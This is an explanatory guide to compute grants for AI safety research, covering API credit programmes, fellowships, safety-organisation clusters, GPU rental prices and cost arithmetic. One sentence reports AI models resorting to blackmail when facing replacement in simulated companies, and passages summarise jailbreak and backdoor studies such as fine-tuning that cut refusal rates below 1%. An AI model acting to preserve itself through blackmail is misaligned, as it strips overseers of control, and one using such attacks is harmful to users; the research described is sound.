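# Compute grants for AI safety researchers: who can apply, how to write the request, and how speed trades against size

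## What compute grants provide and why safety researchers need them

A compute grant gives a research project computing power, or money or credits to buy it. Companies, charities and governments award these grants. Applicants include researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems come to cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's work now consists of experiments on large language models. These models are made up of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The companies that build the models have large numbers of GPUs, while a doctoral student may have a share of a departmental machine and a researcher without an institution may have only a laptop and their own money.

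The Center for AI Safety lends out its own GPUs because, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster*, large models are expensive to run and hard to set up, which keeps many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. The non-profit is justifying its own program and offers no measurement here, but the explanation is plausible, and these obstacles affect some kinds of work more than others.

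### Four forms of support

API credits are prepaid use of a company's hosted models. The researcher's program sends text to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the company charges for each token (a word or piece of a word) sent or received. Anthropic and OpenAI both give researchers API credits. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) also points to recent partnerships through which American science agencies let researchers use model APIs through their grants. Credits let researchers test closed models, which nobody outside the company can run on their own hardware. But because the company keeps the weights, researchers can't see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and they can retrain the model only as far as the company sells that as a service.

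Cloud credits are a dollar balance with a commercial provider such as Google Cloud, which the recipient spends on renting machines at the provider's prices. The recipient can load any open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) onto a rented machine, look inside it and change it. However, the same 2025 paper describes public cloud computing as "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research, but says it suits large, short jobs. Idle Words' *How to apply for and get compute grants (for students)*, a blog post by a student at Carnegie Mellon University, also complains about the cost and recommends saving some credits for deadlines.

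An allocation is a fixed amount of time on a shared supercomputer that must be used by a set date. The American programme NSF ACCESS awards allocations of this kind. The Carnegie Mellon student prefers them to cloud credits because they usually provide far more computing for the same effort spent on applications. The student and some friends put two to three weeks' work into several applications and received more than 100,000 GPU-hours. But users have to wait in a queue and follow the machine's rules, and *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) notes that some supercomputing centres discourage practices that machine-learning researchers consider routine. An allocation also covers only time on particular machines, so a project that also uses a closed model needs a second source of support.

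Cash is the most flexible of the four. Researchers can spend it on API tokens one month and rented GPUs the next, and on an engineer's time if the funder's terms allow. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, is one funder that provides it. But grantees pay the market price, which can change between writing the budget and running the experiment.

### Black-box and white-box work

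The form of compute a project needs depends mainly on whether the researcher needs access to the model's internals. Black-box research uses only inputs and outputs, so API credits are enough. *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which the Center for AI Safety lists among the papers produced with its cluster, is a good example. In it, Pacchiardi and colleagues detect a suspected lie by asking the model a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions. Most evaluations of what a model will do or refuse to do are also black-box. Their cost grows with the number of tokens. A test of 5,000 questions, each asked ten times at 1,000 tokens per exchange, uses 50 million tokens for each model tested.

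White-box research needs a model's weights or activations, so it requires GPUs and an open-weight model. The clearest example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. *Future Lens*, also on the Center's list, examines how well one hidden state (the model's internal numbers at a single point in a text) predicts the words several steps ahead. An API that returns only text can't provide that hidden state.

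Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, usually counts as white-box work too. White-box work is not always expensive. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1%.

A project becomes expensive when it needs many training runs, as work on planted flaws often does. In this work, the researcher trains a hidden fault into a model, such as a backdoor that changes its behaviour when a trigger phrase appears, and then tests whether a detection method finds it. Planting the fault means the researcher knows the right answer in advance, which is never the case with a company's finished product. A convincing test needs a range of faults, as well as clean models for comparison, and each may require a separate training run.

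Some projects need both GPUs and API access. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues) used GPUs to compute attack strings on open-weight models, then used API access to try them on GPT-4 and other closed systems. A researcher who has only GPUs can study open-weight models, but the findings may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

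The size of the model also sets a minimum number of GPUs. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A standard Nvidia H100, the data-centre GPU that most price lists use as a reference, holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes two. Full fine-tuning by the usual method needs roughly sixteen bytes per weight, or about 1,100 gigabytes, which means at least fourteen H100s at once. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer. An applicant therefore has to know how many GPUs the experiment needs at once as well as how many hours it needs in total.

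### What a GPU-hour is, and what it costs

Most hardware awards come in GPU-hours, which are the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one runs. Dividing an award by the hours in its period gives the number of GPUs it can keep running continuously. Three months contain about 2,190 hours, so 10,000 GPU-hours over three months keep about 4.6 GPUs running. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1.4 million GPU-hours over a year keep about 160 running. Researchers rarely use GPUs that evenly, and the holder of the smaller award might instead run eight GPUs for 52 days.

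Converting GPU-hours into running time is easy to get wrong. The Carnegie Mellon student equates "100k+" GPU-hours with running an eight-GPU machine for two and a half years, but that would take about 175,000 GPU-hours. Exactly 100,000 would last about 1.4 years. The type of chip also matters. The student's total is in hours on the A100, which is older and slower than the H100, so an A100 hour provides less compute than an H100 hour.

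In autumn 2026, the market price of renting an H100 was about $2.80 an hour. EconoTimes's *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals on 16 October, citing an unnamed index. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic article on plans to trade computing futures in Chicago, gave $2.77 from the data firm Silicon Data. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, gives an undated figure of $2.82 from the firm's own H100 index.

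A small buyer will probably pay more than $2.74, because the index behind that figure gives extra weight to high-volume rentals. The median advertised rate in the same week, across 36 listings, was $3.53. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a price of $5.97 per H100 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

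| Award in GPU-hours | GPUs running for 3 months | GPUs running for 12 months | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $5.97 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2,740 | $5,970 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.1 | $27,400 | $59,700 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 11 | $274,000 | $597,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 639 | 160 | $3.8 million | $8.4 million |

The price difference matters most to researchers with cloud credits, because they can only spend them with the company that issued them. At the AWS price, $5,000 runs a machine with eight H100s for a little over four days. The same amount in cash, spent at $2.74 per GPU-hour, would run one for nine and a half days.

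Prices also change. The SemiAnalysis index fell from an average of $5.78 in the first quarter of 2024 to $2.79 in July 2025. Unlike a cash grant, an allocation in GPU-hours protects its holder from price changes. Lower prices do not guarantee availability, and SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

### How much computing researchers have

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent count. The team identified 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) among the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract the hardware details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while a few enormous projects pulled the mean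 up to 46. The median project in the survey lasted 123 days, and four GPUs running day and night for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours. That is a rough upper bound for a typical published project, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover nearly all of its hardware use.

These authors used four GPUs but may have wanted many more, and the count leaves out projects that were dropped for lack of hardware. The published figures also tend to be low. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues were able to compare 140 papers with their authors' own reports, and in 46% of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the extra GPUs ran experiments that were left out of the final paper.

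Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers with a similar result: a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They do not give the number of respondents. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. Both works may be drawing on the same survey, so their figures should not be counted as separate findings, and a rating of three out of five suggests only mild dissatisfaction. The figures are consistent with a widespread shortage of compute, but they do not show how many projects it stopped.

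Researchers at well-equipped institutions get a disproportionate share of the available computing. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the universities with the most research activity made up about 71% of users of the American national machines between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* estimates that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing that complex AI work requires. Independent researchers barely appear in the data. Hao and colleagues group them with hospitals and other bodies in a residual category that accounts for 239 of some 6,500 papers.

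Reasonable evidence suggests that the shortage of compute matters less than researchers suppose, but it concerns only how well papers do once they are written. It has little bearing on a researcher who has four GPUs and whose experiment needs fourteen at once. Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations, although the link was stronger when they measured computing power instead of counting chips. At the one conference that releases its rejected papers, those papers had used fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers at leading language-processing conferences.

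None of these figures is specific to safety researchers. The closest category in Hao and colleagues' data is security, which includes adversarial robustness and often overlaps with interpretability. Its median GPU use was lower than that of other fields, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence that safety projects can manage with less compute.

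## API credits from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives outside researchers credits for the company's models, usually up to $1,000. This is the most direct support available for black-box research on closed models, because the credits go straight into an API account and the researcher has no machine to set up. The two companies accept different applicants, but both hold credit recipients to the same usage rules as paying customers.

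### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic created the programme for researchers working on "AI safety and alignment topics we consider high priority", according to its help page *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (16 March 2026). Alignment research studies how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. The application form asks about the team and the research topic. A successful applicant normally gets $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic approves more only in "rare special cases".

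The help page has no list of high-priority topics. The best available guide is probably the set of research areas that Anthropic gives for its fellowship:

- scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail
- AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a model that may be untrustworthy
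- model organisms, or models with deliberately planted flaws
- mechanistic interpretability
- AI security
- model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

Credits suit some of these areas much better than others, since mechanistic interpretability and the building of model organisms are white-box work.

The help page doesn't list a degree or a university post as a requirement, so independent researchers can apply. Applicants must be in a country where Anthropic's Claude models are officially available. A research programme with many members should apply once, through a single account, and share the credits among its members.

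Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and promptly notifies only the successful applicants. The company explains that it receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and it reserves the right to reject any of them without giving a reason. It doesn't publish an acceptance rate on the page. A researcher with a deadline should therefore have another way to pay for the experiment, and Anthropic suggests buying credits in the meantime. Rejected applicants can reapply with updated information after significant time has passed.

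The credits cover only Anthropic's standard public models used through the API, not the Claude chat application. Anthropic limits access to unreleased models to a small number of partners who test them before launch. The credits don't cover fine-tuning either, because Anthropic offers it only as a preview through Amazon's Bedrock service, where the credits don't apply. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment on a retired model can use a separate form to request access to certain ones, but they pay the standard price.

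### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for any of its publicly available models. Its affiliation rules are stricter than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must have an active affiliation with an academic institution or another research organisation, or belong to a non-profit that does research, which excludes researchers who work entirely on their own. They must also be in a country that OpenAI's API supports. Reviewers check that the applicant and the institution are genuine, to prevent fraud, and judge whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities. OpenAI particularly encourages applications from early-stage researchers and those with little money or institutional support.

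OpenAI accepts a wider range of topics than Anthropic, but it has published two different lists. Both include alignment, fairness, the effects of AI on society, and misuse. The grants portal adds interpretability, robustness, and work drawing on other disciplines such as philosophy. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* omits those three and adds four others: human-AI interaction, economic impacts, how models generalise to new tasks, and models that handle images or sound. A project whose topic is on only one list is still worth submitting, since OpenAI also invites suggestions for other areas through the portal. Neither list specifies whether the credits cover fine-tuning, so an applicant who needs it should ask first.

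OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and emails every applicant after the review. Credits then take up to four weeks to reach successful applicants' accounts according to the grants portal, or four to six weeks according to the FAQ and the application page. Someone who just misses the March review might not receive credits until late July or August.

OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't extend them. A researcher who needs more has to submit a new application describing the progress so far. The credits also stay with the account and institution named in the application, so a doctoral student who moves to another university loses access to them and must apply again.

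New accounts can run into rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. A researcher on the free tier has to register a payment card before asking for a higher limit. OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card to verify it but still charges the research to the credits.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Researcher Access programme is still open. *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in an independent directory of start-up offers, lists it as no longer available as of 14 September 2026. However, OpenAI's pages still describe how to apply, and R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, about a launch on 29 July 2026, treats the programme as active. The directory is weak evidence because it covers offers to companies, so its listing may mean only that start-ups can no longer use this route. The portal's notice that applications had reopened dates from early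 2025, so applicants should check that it is still accepting forms before they write a proposal.

### What $1,000 buys

How many experiments the credits cover depends on the model and the type of experiment. A test of 2,000 prompts, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, uses 4 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the test costs $16 plus $40, or $56. A $1,000 award would pay for 17 such tests.

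An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the program running the agent usually sends the model the whole record of the task so far, so the input grows much faster than the output. A run with 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $5 on Opus 5.5, so $1,000 pays for 200 runs.

The table applies the same sums to other models, using the list prices that Anthropic and OpenAI published in autumn 2026.

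| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the 2,000-prompt test | Full tests for $1,000 | Cost of one agent run | Agent runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $112 | 8 | $10 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $56 | 17 | $5 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $28 | 35 | $2.50 | 400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.40 | 714 | $0.13 | 8,000 |
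| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $140 | 7 | $12.50 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $28 | 35 | $2.50 | 400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.40 | 714 | $0.13 | 8,000 |

These figures are for fairly short prompts. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI also charges more for long prompts. On GPT-6 Astra, for example, the input price doubles and the output price rises to $75. An agent's transcript can get that long late in a task.

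The length of the answers matters even more. Output accounts for $40 of the $56 on Opus 5.5. If the model writes out its reasoning and uses 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 1,000, the same test costs $216. A pilot of 50 prompts costs little and shows how long the answers are, so researchers should run one before setting a budget.

Two discounts can make the award last longer. The first is from Anthropic, which halves its prices for batch processing, where the researcher submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits a fixed set of questions and cuts the cost of the Opus 5.5 test to $28. It works poorly for agents because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

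Agents benefit more from prompt caching, in which the company stores text the program has already sent and charges much less to read it again. If 900,000 of the agent's 1 million input tokens are repeats, reading them from the cache on Opus 5.5 costs $0.18, sending and storing the other 100,000 costs $0.50, and the output costs $1. The run then costs $1.68 instead of $5. For an evaluation with 100 tasks, each attempted five times, the total falls from $2,500 to $840, which is within a single award.

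A standard award is therefore enough for a respectable black-box study of one company's models. The 50-million-token test described earlier would cost $600 on Opus 5.5 if input and output were equal in length, or $300 with batch processing. Comparing models from different developers takes more planning because each company's credits work only on its own models. Older models can also be expensive to test. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so the 2,000-prompt test would cost $210.

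### Usage policies and red-teaming

Both companies require funded researchers to follow their ordinary usage policies. This causes the most trouble for red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. A common form is jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, so a study may consist almost entirely of prompts that the policies forbid.

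Anthropic acts when the share of violating prompts from an organisation passes a threshold, and it treats credit recipients the same as everyone else. An approved proposal on jailbreaking doesn't protect the account used for the work. The risk probably extends to colleagues, because if a research group follows Anthropic's advice and shares one account, one member's red-teaming counts towards the whole group's violation rate.

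Anthropic names two alternatives. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. Researchers who focus on jailbreaking can apply to the company's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program. Neither option covers researchers who know nobody at the company and want to study other harmful behaviour, such as how readily a model helps with fraud.

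OpenAI's position is similar. It invites research on misuse and asks specifically about approaches to red-teaming, but tells researchers that its usage policy still applies to them. Researchers who think they received a warning or lost access by mistake can appeal through the help centre, but only after the experiment has stopped, which could be serious for someone close to a deadline.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by doing their early work on open-weight models, although they then need GPUs as well as credits. Anyone planning to test the results on a closed model should first ask the company for written permission, though neither programme guarantees it.

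### Fellowships that include compute

Researchers who need much more than $1,000 and are willing to work full-time on a project close to a developer's own interests can apply for a fellowship. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for compute, along with mentoring from the company's researchers. Fellowships last four months, so the total is about $60,000, sixty times the usual credit award. At the market price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, $15,000 would rent seven H100s for the whole month.

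Anthropic announced the programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. By autumn 2026, it counted more than 200 fellows. It reported that over 65% had published work from the fellowship and over 35% had joined the company full-time. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. The company accepts applications throughout the year, and the deadline for the January 2027 cohort was 18 October 2026.

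Fellows also receive a stipend, which Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts at a little more than $65,000 over four months. The article lists five streams, including AI security and reinforcement learning as well as AI safety, so not every place is for safety research.

An Anthropic fellowship is a poor substitute for a grant if the researcher already has a project, because mentors propose the ideas and fellows pick one and shape it. A fellowship also doesn't guarantee special access to Claude. In a job description for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic told applicants that they would mainly use outside tools such as open-source models and public APIs.

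OpenAI has started a similar fellowship. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, in *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, it offers the same amounts, paying fellows $3,850 a week and providing about $15,000 a month in compute credits, with no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Applications for the pilot closed on 3 May 2026, and it runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027.

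### Google's credits and the programmes for other sciences

Google is the other large developer with a comparable offer. Its Gemini Academic Program lets academics apply for API credits and higher rate limits, according to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Google reviews applications monthly but doesn't say how large the awards are. Applicants, including doctoral students, must be at an academic institution or academic research organisation and in a supported country.

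Safety is a small part of Google's programme, which covers evaluations of factuality and safety, robotics, scientific discovery, and work with images and video. In a testimonial on the page, one research group that received support describes testing whether distractions such as pop-up windows mislead Gemini when it operates a computer. Google can withdraw access and credits at its discretion, so relying on them for a long project is risky.

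American researchers may also be able to get developers' credits through the National AI Research Resource, a federal scheme.

Several larger programmes have similar names but serve other fields. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes free Claude credits for projects in fields such as biology, medicine and physics. The External Researcher Access Program is the better fit for AI safety researchers. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the access lasts through 2027 and that each recipient can invite four collaborators. This may help a safety researcher write code or analyse data, but it is much less useful for testing a model, since an experiment with thousands of prompts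 needs the API.

### Who chooses the researchers

In all these programmes, the developer decides whose research on its models it will fund, and on which questions. A company could favour research that is unlikely to embarrass it, and applicants who expect this may propose less controversial topics. Anthropic gives no reasons for rejecting an application, so outsiders can't check whether it rejects projects critical of the company more often than others.

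Anthropic has supported some research that reflects badly on the industry. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, and models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. But Anthropic's staff propose the fellows' projects, so this example shows only that the company will support research that produces alarming findings on questions it has chosen.

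The credits give the companies limited power over research, because anyone in a supported country can buy access, and at these prices a charity or university could cover a typical study. The companies have more power through their usage policies, since they can suspend any account that breaks the rules, including a paying customer's. They have the most power over research on unreleased models, because researchers can't buy access to those.

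The public argument about independence has therefore centred on the few outside evaluators to whom developers give access to their internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October 2026, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Earlier that week, Reuters had found that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

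Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators address the fear that a company will suppress bad news, but Anthropic still decides who gets access and at which tier. It has given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

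OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot programme the company announced in November appeared much more restrictive.

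## Clusters run by safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety and Foresight

The Center for AI Safety opened a GPU cluster to outside researchers in February 2023, free of charge. The cluster suited white-box work, for which API credits are of little use. By late November 2026, however, the center was not accepting new outside applications. Earlier that year, Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, opened two hubs that offer compute, desks and cash, though its terms suit only some safety projects.

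### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The cluster appears to have shrunk by more than two-thirds in about a year. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* listed 256 A100s, in 32 machines of eight GPUs each. By late November 2026, the Center put the size at 80 GPUs. If every GPU ran all year, the cluster would have supplied about 2.2 million GPU-hours at its earlier size and would supply about 700,000 at its later one.

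Fast links between the machines let a single job run on several at once. Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights would have fitted on two machines.

The Center for AI Safety intended its cluster mainly for professors. On its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, it also invited others to apply but warned that capacity was limited. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes typically got access to only some of the machines.

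The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets out the rules as they stood in November 2025. A principal investigator proposed a specific project and could add up to four collaborators without further approval. Access lasted one or two four-month periods. These periods ended in early February, June and October, just after the deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences. To keep access, the investigator had to report on the research at the end of each period. When deciding on an extension, the Center considered the new proposal and what the team had already produced on the cluster.

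The Center set no limit on GPU-hours for these projects and shared out the machines through a queue. Large jobs waited longer, as did jobs from groups that had recently used a lot of GPU time. A job could run for at most 48 hours unless staff agreed to more. The Center also warned that reserving GPUs could be impossible in the weeks before a conference deadline.

Projects had to focus on the safety of machine learning, and the Center was particularly interested in transparency and in protecting language models against attacks. It excluded work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks, even if that work would also improve safety. For example, a project to improve a medical chatbot's reasoning so that it gives safer advice would probably not have qualified.

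The Center's 2024 paper *Safetywashing* provides an argument for this rule. It found that scores on most language-model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, closely track general capability (summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*, 2024). Work that raises those scores may therefore add little to what ordinary progress would achieve anyway. The rule is harder to apply to interpretability, since a better understanding of a model can also help its developer make it more capable.

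While its cluster still had 256 GPUs, the Center for AI Safety limited new outside access to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It had closed the public application form by November 2025, and a year later it was accepting no new outside applicants.

The Center gives no reason for the closure. Its application form mentions "current limited capacity", but that wording dates from when the cluster still had 256 GPUs. Cost is a plausible explanation. At the autumn 2026 market rate of $2.74 per H100-hour, 256 GPUs would cost about $6.1 million a year and 80 about $1.9 million, but the Center uses older A100s and doesn't publish what it pays for them.

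### What researchers did with it

By November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #28*, 2023). A year later, the Center reported 350 researchers and 109 papers in total, with more than 4,000 citations. The cluster's page gives lower figures of more than 150 researchers and about 100 papers, which are probably out of date.

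Several of these papers depended on training models or running them at large scale. *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund and colleagues, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" doesn't automatically learn that "B is A". To test this, the researchers had to control what the model learned. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activations during training to make it resist failures its developers hadn't anticipated.

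*HarmBench*, by Mazeika and colleagues, is a standard test for comparing automated attacks on language models. These comparisons can take a lot of compute because each method has to run against each model. The American and British AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

It is hard to tell how many of the 109 papers would have appeared without the cluster. In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 user survey, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have been impossible in its current scope, and the other 30% said the cluster made their work significantly faster. Some labs could presumably have run a smaller version of the same study. The Center doesn't say how many labs replied, and those that did had a reason to praise a free service they wanted to keep. The 109 papers also include some by the Center's own staff,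 such as *HarmBench*, so the total overstates what outside researchers gained.

### Foresight's hubs in San Francisco and Berlin

Foresight's hubs, called AI Nodes, opened on 1 April 2026, according to Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin node. Foresight has since added a partner site in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight's autumn 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, let applicants request a grant, office space, access to private computing clusters, or any combination of the three.

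Foresight doesn't say how many GPUs the clusters have. In an invitation to an early open evening in Berlin, it described private computing on the premises as "coming online soon". In his diary for April and May 2026, Royes describes shared lunches, talks and workshops, but doesn't mention anyone running experiments on local machines. This is weak evidence, since a diary of events might well leave that out. Anyone planning a large training run should ask about the number and type of GPUs before applying.

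Foresight Institute's cash grants may be worth more than access to its machines. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and $100,000 would pay for about 36,500 H100-hours at $2.74 each. Under the terms that applied in June 2026, in an earlier version of *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, Foresight asked applicants to state how much compute they needed and why. It then gave eligible projects either a compute budget or access to local machines, which it offered especially to projects concerned with privacy.

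Individuals, teams and organisations can apply, but a company should explain why it needs a grant. Foresight strongly favours people who will work regularly at a hub or spend dedicated periods there, so a researcher who wants only remote access to GPUs has a poor chance.

The choice of topics is a further obstacle, because a standard interpretability project would not fit easily into any of the autumn call's three parts. The part closest to AI safety covered cooperation between people and AI systems, AI insurance, and independent institutions that assess AI risk. Another funded science such as nanotechnology and brain emulation. The third, "Local Compute", funded projects that build small clusters for individuals and communities to own, rather than offering GPU time.

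Foresight's staff first check each proposal for fit and quality, then send the strong ones to technical advisers. Foresight may follow up with written questions or a short call. It judges how far a project could reduce existential risk from AI and whether the team can deliver concrete results within one to three years. It welcomes speculative projects and prefers teams that use AI to automate their work over those that need a large staff.

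Foresight now also requires grantees to publish their code, data and results as open source, which in June was only a preference. This could be a problem for safety researchers who collect working jailbreaks or information about dangerous capabilities, since others could misuse the published data.

The process also became slower during 2026. In June, Foresight had quarterly deadlines and took about two months to review applications. For the autumn call, the deadline was 31 October and review took about three months, so applicants could expect an answer around the end of January 2027. Foresight does not give unsuccessful applicants individual feedback.

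### Should a funder run machines or pay for cloud computing?

Funders can supply compute by running a cluster, as the Center does, or by giving researchers money or credits for the cloud. The Center's cluster runs on machines in Oracle's cloud, so both approaches can use a commercial provider's hardware. The main difference is whether the funder or the researcher manages the hardware.

One argument for giving researchers money for cloud computing is that running a cluster takes specialised skill, and a safety charity has no obvious advantage over companies that do it for a living. Researchers with a cloud balance can also choose the chip that suits the experiment and stop paying when it ends. A cluster ties everyone to the same hardware, and the Center still had A100s in late 2026, long after faster chips became available.

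Grant money can also cover costs that other programmes leave out. Google's TPU programme, for example, lends researchers its own AI chips but leaves them to pay for other cloud services, so a small grant for those services can give them access to far more computing than the same money could buy.

The best reason to use a cluster is the help that comes with it. The Center for AI Safety ran a help desk, stored popular models and datasets so that users didn't each have to download them, and usually handled requests for other models within 24 hours. Researchers who rent their own machines do this work themselves and pay for their mistakes. Accidentally leaving eight H100s on over a weekend costs about $1,050 at $2.74 per GPU per hour.

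A cluster can also be cheaper per hour, but only if researchers keep it busy. A funder renting in bulk might pay about $2.74 an hour, while a researcher renting alone might pay the median advertised rate of $3.53. But the funder also has to pay someone to run the cluster. As a rough guide, Foresight Institute's *AI Node Manager (San Francisco)* (2026) lists a salary of $110,000 to $145,000 a year for managing a hub, and a cluster engineer might well earn more.

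A salary of $145,000 adds 21 cents to each available GPU-hour on an 80-GPU cluster, which brings the cost to $2.95. The funder pays this whether or not anyone is using the machines. If the machines are in use 60% of the time, each hour of actual use costs $4.91. The cluster is cheaper than the $3.53 rate only if it is in use at least 84% of the time. Small clusters cost much more per GPU-hour, because the same salary spread over eight GPUs would add $2.07.

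Such heavy use is hard to sustain when researchers all want GPUs before the same conference deadlines. The Center doesn't publish how busy its machines are, but it reported 77 new papers in 2024. If it had 256 GPUs throughout that year, they could have supplied about 29,000 GPU-hours per paper, roughly two and a half times the upper estimate given earlier for a typical published project. Idle machines could explain the difference, but so could abandoned projects or unusually large experiments.

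Foresight gives other reasons for local ownership of computing. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* warns that renting exposes researchers' data, that prices are rising, and that providers or governments could cut off access. Royes likewise argues in *Today is a big day for Foresight* that organisations working on hard problems need "compute they can trust".

The evidence for these concerns is mixed. Despite some recent increases, H100 rental prices in autumn 2026 were about half their early 2024 level, so a funder that signed a long lease then to avoid price rises would have overpaid. The concern about access is better supported, because on-demand H100s were in short supply in early 2026. Owning machines can keep confidential data away from a cloud company, but a small organisation may find it harder to protect them from intruders.

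Foresight suggests that owners could recover some of the cost by selling idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. This would help with low use, but machines bought partly for security would then process strangers' requests.

A charity's cluster can also become unavailable, as happened to researchers who hoped to use the Center's. A funder can likewise stop awarding credits, but researchers can then move to another provider and pay the normal price. Researchers who lose access to a cluster also have to move their data and rebuild their setup elsewhere.

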